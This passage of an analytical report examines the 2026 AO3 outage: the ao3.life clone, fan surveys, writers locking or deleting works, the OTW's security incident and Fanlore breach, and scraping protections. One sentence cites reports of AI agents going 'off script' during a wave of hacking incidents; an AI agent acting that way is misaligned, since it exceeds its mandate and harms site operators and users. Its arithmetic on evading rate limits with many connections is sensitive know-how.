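The number of fans who held each of these views is unclear. Visitors to ao3.life had been almost evenly divided in its creator's survey, in which 3,184 (49%) said that the site made them happy and 3,057 (47%) said that it did not. Prada, by contrast, wrote that "everyone revolted" against the site.

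The percentages don't add up to 100. Working back from them gives a total of about 6,500 answers, of which between 200 and 320 were neither yes nor no. The survey may have had a third option, such as "not sure", but the creator doesn't mention one.

More seriously, the poll ran on the site, so it missed everyone who refused to visit, and it didn't separate readers from writers. If each of the 2,000 or so removal requests came from a different person who also voted no, those people would account for about two-thirds of the no votes. In that case, most readers may have liked the site while most writers hated it, but several other explanations fit the figures equally well.

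The question also didn't cover whether the site was right to publish the stories. A reader could be delighted to find a favourite story again and still think somebody should have asked the writer. Despite the narrow lead, the creator said the result had helped them realise they were doing the wrong thing. They also wrote that people on Reddit and Twitter had been "really mean" while there was "a lot of love on other channels", so anyone who followed the argument in only one place probably got a lopsided impression.

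Minkel used an online form, *Fansplaining/AO3 Outage*, to invite people with "feelings about the past few weeks" to share them, and said she especially wanted to hear from fan fiction writers. Respondents could use a pseudonym or stay anonymous in the article, but had to give a working email address. She stopped accepting responses at 100, which totaled 42,000 words.

The responses can't show what share of AO3's 12 million users, or even of its writers, objected to the folders. The respondents were self-selected, and people who write 420 words about something are usually bothered by it. Fans who already followed Minkel's work were probably among the first to see the form. Its introduction mentioned "readers vs writers" and linked to her earlier essay on fan fiction as "content", which may have steered some of the answers.

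They are better evidence of why people objected. Minkel wanted to hear what fans would say away from social media, where algorithms spread the angriest posts furthest. The caption to her article's main photograph quotes one comment: "Fandom is a community, and this is the opposite of community-oriented behavior." The caption doesn't identify the speaker or what "this" refers to, but the complaint fits the writers' side of the argument.

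Minkel's own explanation starts long before the outage. Fans once tended to post stories in the places where they talked to one another, such as mailing lists and LiveJournal. AO3 gave the stories a separate home, and the conversation moved to other sites. Since then, she argues, AO3 has gained huge numbers of readers with few connections to the fandoms whose stories they read. These readers are more likely to see fan fiction as content that a website supplies and less likely to think about its author.

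The arguments over Etsy and WordStream support Minkel's view that the outage did not create these tensions, but her explanation fits the folders less well. Someone who has saved hundreds of stories over the years and sorts them for strangers during a crisis is hardly a casual consumer, and may well have left more comments than most readers. Some of the people who upset writers were probably devoted fans who thought they were helping.

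### Plans to lock and delete

Minkel reports that by the time the first anger had died down, some writers were saying they would delete all their works as soon as AO3 came back. It is unclear how many did. A mass departure is unlikely, because people often don't carry out plans they announce during an argument, and by 20 November people had gone back to posting, reading and commenting on AO3. Individual writers could easily have left without much notice, though.

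AO3's public total of works would not settle the matter. It grew by more than 6,000 works a day between June and late October, so even several thousand deletions could go unnoticed. Locking is even harder to detect from outside, because a locked story remains on the site.

Deleting a story does not remove the copies in folders and on mirrors, and may increase demand for them. Once the original is gone, readers can get the story only from those copies, and people who saved it have a new reason to share it. The writer also loses the simplest way to support a takedown request, which is to link to the original on her own AO3 account.

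A writer who locks her stories keeps the originals, so she can still point to them when she finds a copy. Readers with accounts can keep reading and have less need of a folder. But she no longer hears from readers without accounts, as writers had already discovered when they locked their work after the Hugging Face scrape in 2025.

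## AO3's return and what is known of the security incident

Writers could not lock or delete anything until AO3 let them log in again. The Organization for Transformative Works (2026) posted its first progress report at 00:00 UTC on 6 November, a week after disclosing the security incident. It wrote that the repairs were "proceeding well" and that its original estimate of two to four weeks still looked right.

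The repairs had also released email notices about kudos and new chapters that had been in a queue since October, so people were getting them while AO3 was offline. The OTW assured them that the emails were genuine, which was probably necessary because an unexpected email from a site with a security problem looks a lot like phishing.

### Back online with features missing

AO3 reopened at 08:00 UTC on Sunday 15 November, 17 days after the shutdown. One fan quoted by Keaten wrote on Threads, "we've all agreed we don't need to sleep tonight". So many people came back at once that the OTW deliberately made visitors wait before the site loaded.

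Drafts survived the shutdown because AO3 had paused its usual deletion of drafts after 30 days. It kept the pause in place until 29 November so that writers could log in and save their work. Each draft still showed its original deletion date, which could mislead writers. A chapter started on 10 October, for example, showed a date in early November that had already passed, though the chapter was safe for another two weeks. By 29 November every draft from before the shutdown was more than 30 days old, so writers who hadn't logged in by then probably lost theirs.

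New users had to wait until 17 November, when AO3 resumed sending invitations. In June, AO3 had reported gaining around 250,000 accounts a month. At that rate, the 19 days without invitations delayed about 150,000 people.

On 19 November AO3 closed again, from 11:27 to 23:47 UTC, for what the OTW called "preventative maintenance". The OTW had warned in October that it might need to do this, and did not say what it had worked on.

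The most recent notice is from 4 December. In it, the OTW wrote that AO3 was still running "in a degraded state" and that it could not say when the missing features would return. Three were still unavailable:

- Icons, the small pictures that people choose for their accounts and collections. The OTW says it has kept the files and is just not displaying them.
- Importing, which lets a writer bring in a story from another website without pasting it by hand. Writers who had posted chapters elsewhere during the outage might have found this useful.
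- Downloads in any format except HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. Readers can still save a story and open it in a browser without an internet connection, but they can't get an EPUB for an e-reader unless they convert the file themselves.

The OTW said on 15 November that leaving features off had let it reopen sooner. In December it said it was working out which "security measures" it needed before it could turn those features back on. It has not said that any of the features played a part in the incident, or that it restricted downloads to stop people copying stories.

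All three, though, make AO3's servers process material that users supply, whether a picture, the address of another website or a story to convert into an e-book. Attackers often look for flaws in software that does this kind of work, because a carefully prepared file can sometimes make it run their instructions. An HTML download needs much less processing, since a story on AO3 is already a web page. This could explain why the OTW left that one format on, but it is only a guess.

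### What the OTW has said about the incident

The OTW's description of the incident has hardly changed since October. On 15 November, the OTW wrote that it had "no reason to believe that the user database was compromised" but still could not rule out a breach of it, and it advised people to change their AO3 passwords now that they could log in.

After two weeks of investigation, the OTW had reported no sign of a theft, which is mildly reassuring. But it is hard to prove that nothing was taken. Investigators mostly depend on logs, the records a computer keeps of what people and programs do on it. Logs may not include every time somebody reads a file, and an intruder with enough access can delete them.

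The OTW has hired a security firm, which it hasn't named, to review the incident and look for other weaknesses. It refused to describe its changes "at this time", so it may say more later. Waiting is reasonable because describing the original weakness could help somebody attack AO3 again before the repairs are finished. But users can't judge how serious the incident was or how well the repairs have worked.

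Much of the press called the incident a hack. The headline of *The World’s Favorite Fanfiction Website Has Finally Returned* (Parrish, 2026) attributes the outage to a hack, but the article itself uses only the term "security incident". Brown's headline for CNN also used "hacked". The headlines may well be right, since a break-in by an outsider is the most obvious reason to close a site for 17 days and hire a security firm. But a security incident can also be a leaked volunteer password or a dangerous flaw found before anyone exploits it.

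### Whether AI played a part

The OTW has ruled out the PHP flaws that other websites were fixing when AO3 closed, but those flaws help to explain why AI came under suspicion. *AI Is Changing Everything About Hacking. No One Knows What Happens Next* (Koebler, 2026) reported that people using AI tools had found the flaws, in a month that some were calling "Black October". *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet* (Heer, 2026) quotes a list of websites that went offline to install the fix, including government sites in Germany and Finland, some European hospitals and schools, and the forum 4chan. On the day AO3 closed, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) described a wave of such incidents, some involving AI agents that had gone "off script".

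When the Associated Press asked about AO3 two weeks later, Mel Stanfill, a professor at the University of Central Florida, said that sites should expect more incidents of this kind "in the age of AI-enabled coding", because people can now find and use flaws much faster. Stanfill, who has written about moderating huge sites with volunteers, is a volunteer for the OTW's academic journal but does not speak for the organisation.

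Keaten's article presents Stanfill's remark as an expert saying that AI "might have been a factor", but the quoted words are only a general comment about security. The article doesn't indicate that Stanfill had inside knowledge of what happened at AO3. Stanfill also called the site's return "relatively quick" and compared the outage to a recent one at Microsoft, adding that even organisations with billions in revenue struggle with these problems.

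The general point is sensible, and it makes AI more likely to have been involved than it would have been a few years earlier. But people broke into websites long before they had AI, often with stolen passwords or through outdated software. The OTW has not mentioned AI in connection with the incident. Without knowing how the incident happened, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it required AI.

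### The Fanlore breach in August

In August 2026, before the AO3 incident, the OTW discovered that somebody had got into Fanlore, its fan-history wiki. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Fanlore Data Breach*, the breach exposed about 145,000 email addresses, along with usernames and hashed passwords. The OTW itself sent the exposed data to Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have appeared in a breach.

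Some of those passwords were badly protected because Fanlore had stored them with MD5, an old method that computers can calculate so fast that a thief can test billions of guesses a second on ordinary graphics hardware. Fanlore had stored the rest with PBKDF2, which repeats its calculation many times to slow down each guess. It is safest to assume that somebody has worked out any short password stored as MD5.

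No published source says that the same people were behind the Fanlore and AO3 incidents. A shared software flaw is not very likely, because Fanlore runs on MediaWiki, the PHP program behind Wikipedia, and AO3 doesn't use PHP. A reused password seems more plausible. If a volunteer with special access to AO3 had used the same password on Fanlore, someone who stole it could have tried it on both sites. That would fit the order of events, but so would a coincidence, and there is no evidence that a password was reused.

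The Fanlore breach shows that the OTW has been willing to admit when somebody has taken user data. This makes its statement about AO3's database a little easier to believe, though the OTW was less sure of the facts in October and November.

### The incident and ao3.life

The creator of ao3.life denied any connection with whoever was behind the incident, and nobody has published evidence of one. Parrish writes that the imitation sites used stories scraped from AO3 before the shutdown. This is consistent with the creator's account and with the old versions of stories that writers found on the clone.

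The OTW did not suggest a link either. On 1 November, the day the creator probably started work, it posted advice on Tumblr about scams that took advantage of the outage. *AO3 Returns After 'Security Incident' Took The Fan Fiction Website Offline* (Carpenter, 2026) summarises the advice as telling people not to download files from just anyone, not to fall for offers of "private access to AO3", and not to believe any site that claimed to be an AO3 mirror. The OTW didn't accuse the mirrors of causing the outage.

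Before ao3.life closed, nobody seems to have checked how many works it had from AO3's last week online, which would have been a better test of the creator's denial. AO3 was gaining thousands of works a day, so writers must have posted tens of thousands that week. Readers would have downloaded the popular ones, but hardly anyone would have saved the first chapter of an obscure story posted an hour before the shutdown. Somebody with a stolen copy of AO3's database would have had all of that week's works. If ao3.life had included nearly all of them, shared folders and old datasets could not easily have explained it.

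The only connection anyone has shown is the outage itself, which left readers looking for copies.

### What protects a story now

A writer who posts a story today has much the same protection as before the shutdown. Some of the OTW's undisclosed changes may also make scraping harder, but the organization hasn't said so.

The archive lock is still the most useful setting, but anyone with an account can open a locked story, and AO3 had 12 million accounts in October. The invitation queue slows down anyone who wants a thousand bot accounts, but it doesn't stop one person who is willing to wait for an invitation.

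Thieves can avoid the queue for an AO3 account by stealing one. AO3 has described people selling stolen accounts to buyers who thought the sale was legitimate. Its Policy & Abuse committee returns these accounts to their owners, but it can't restore works the buyer has deleted. Anyone who controls a stolen account can also read every locked story its owner could, so a strong password protects other people's stories as well as the owner's.

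AO3's rate limits are less effective the more connections a scraper uses. Under a hypothetical limit of one story per second per connection, copying all 18.82 million works through a single connection would take about 218 days, giving AO3's volunteers plenty of time to notice. With 100 connections that looked unrelated, it would take just over two days.

The limits also do much less to stop someone who already has an old copy of the archive and only wants to add new stories. At the same hypothetical speed, a single connection could collect 6,000 new works, roughly a day's worth, in an hour and 40 minutes. Several people already have large copies, so somebody could realistically build the next clone this way.

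AO3 could block more bots if it were willing to inconvenience readers. During the 2023 attack, it temporarily used a strict Cloudflare setting and CAPTCHAs, and acknowledged that some browsers and older devices could no longer open the site.

The current limit on downloads does little to prevent copying, whatever the OTW's reason for it. Scrapers mostly collect web pages, which are already HTML. A reader can still share a locked story by uploading its HTML file to a folder. The creator of ao3.life had built a system to convert mixed files into EPUBs, so HTML files would hardly have slowed it down. The limit most affects people who read on e-readers, including some who depend on them for large print.
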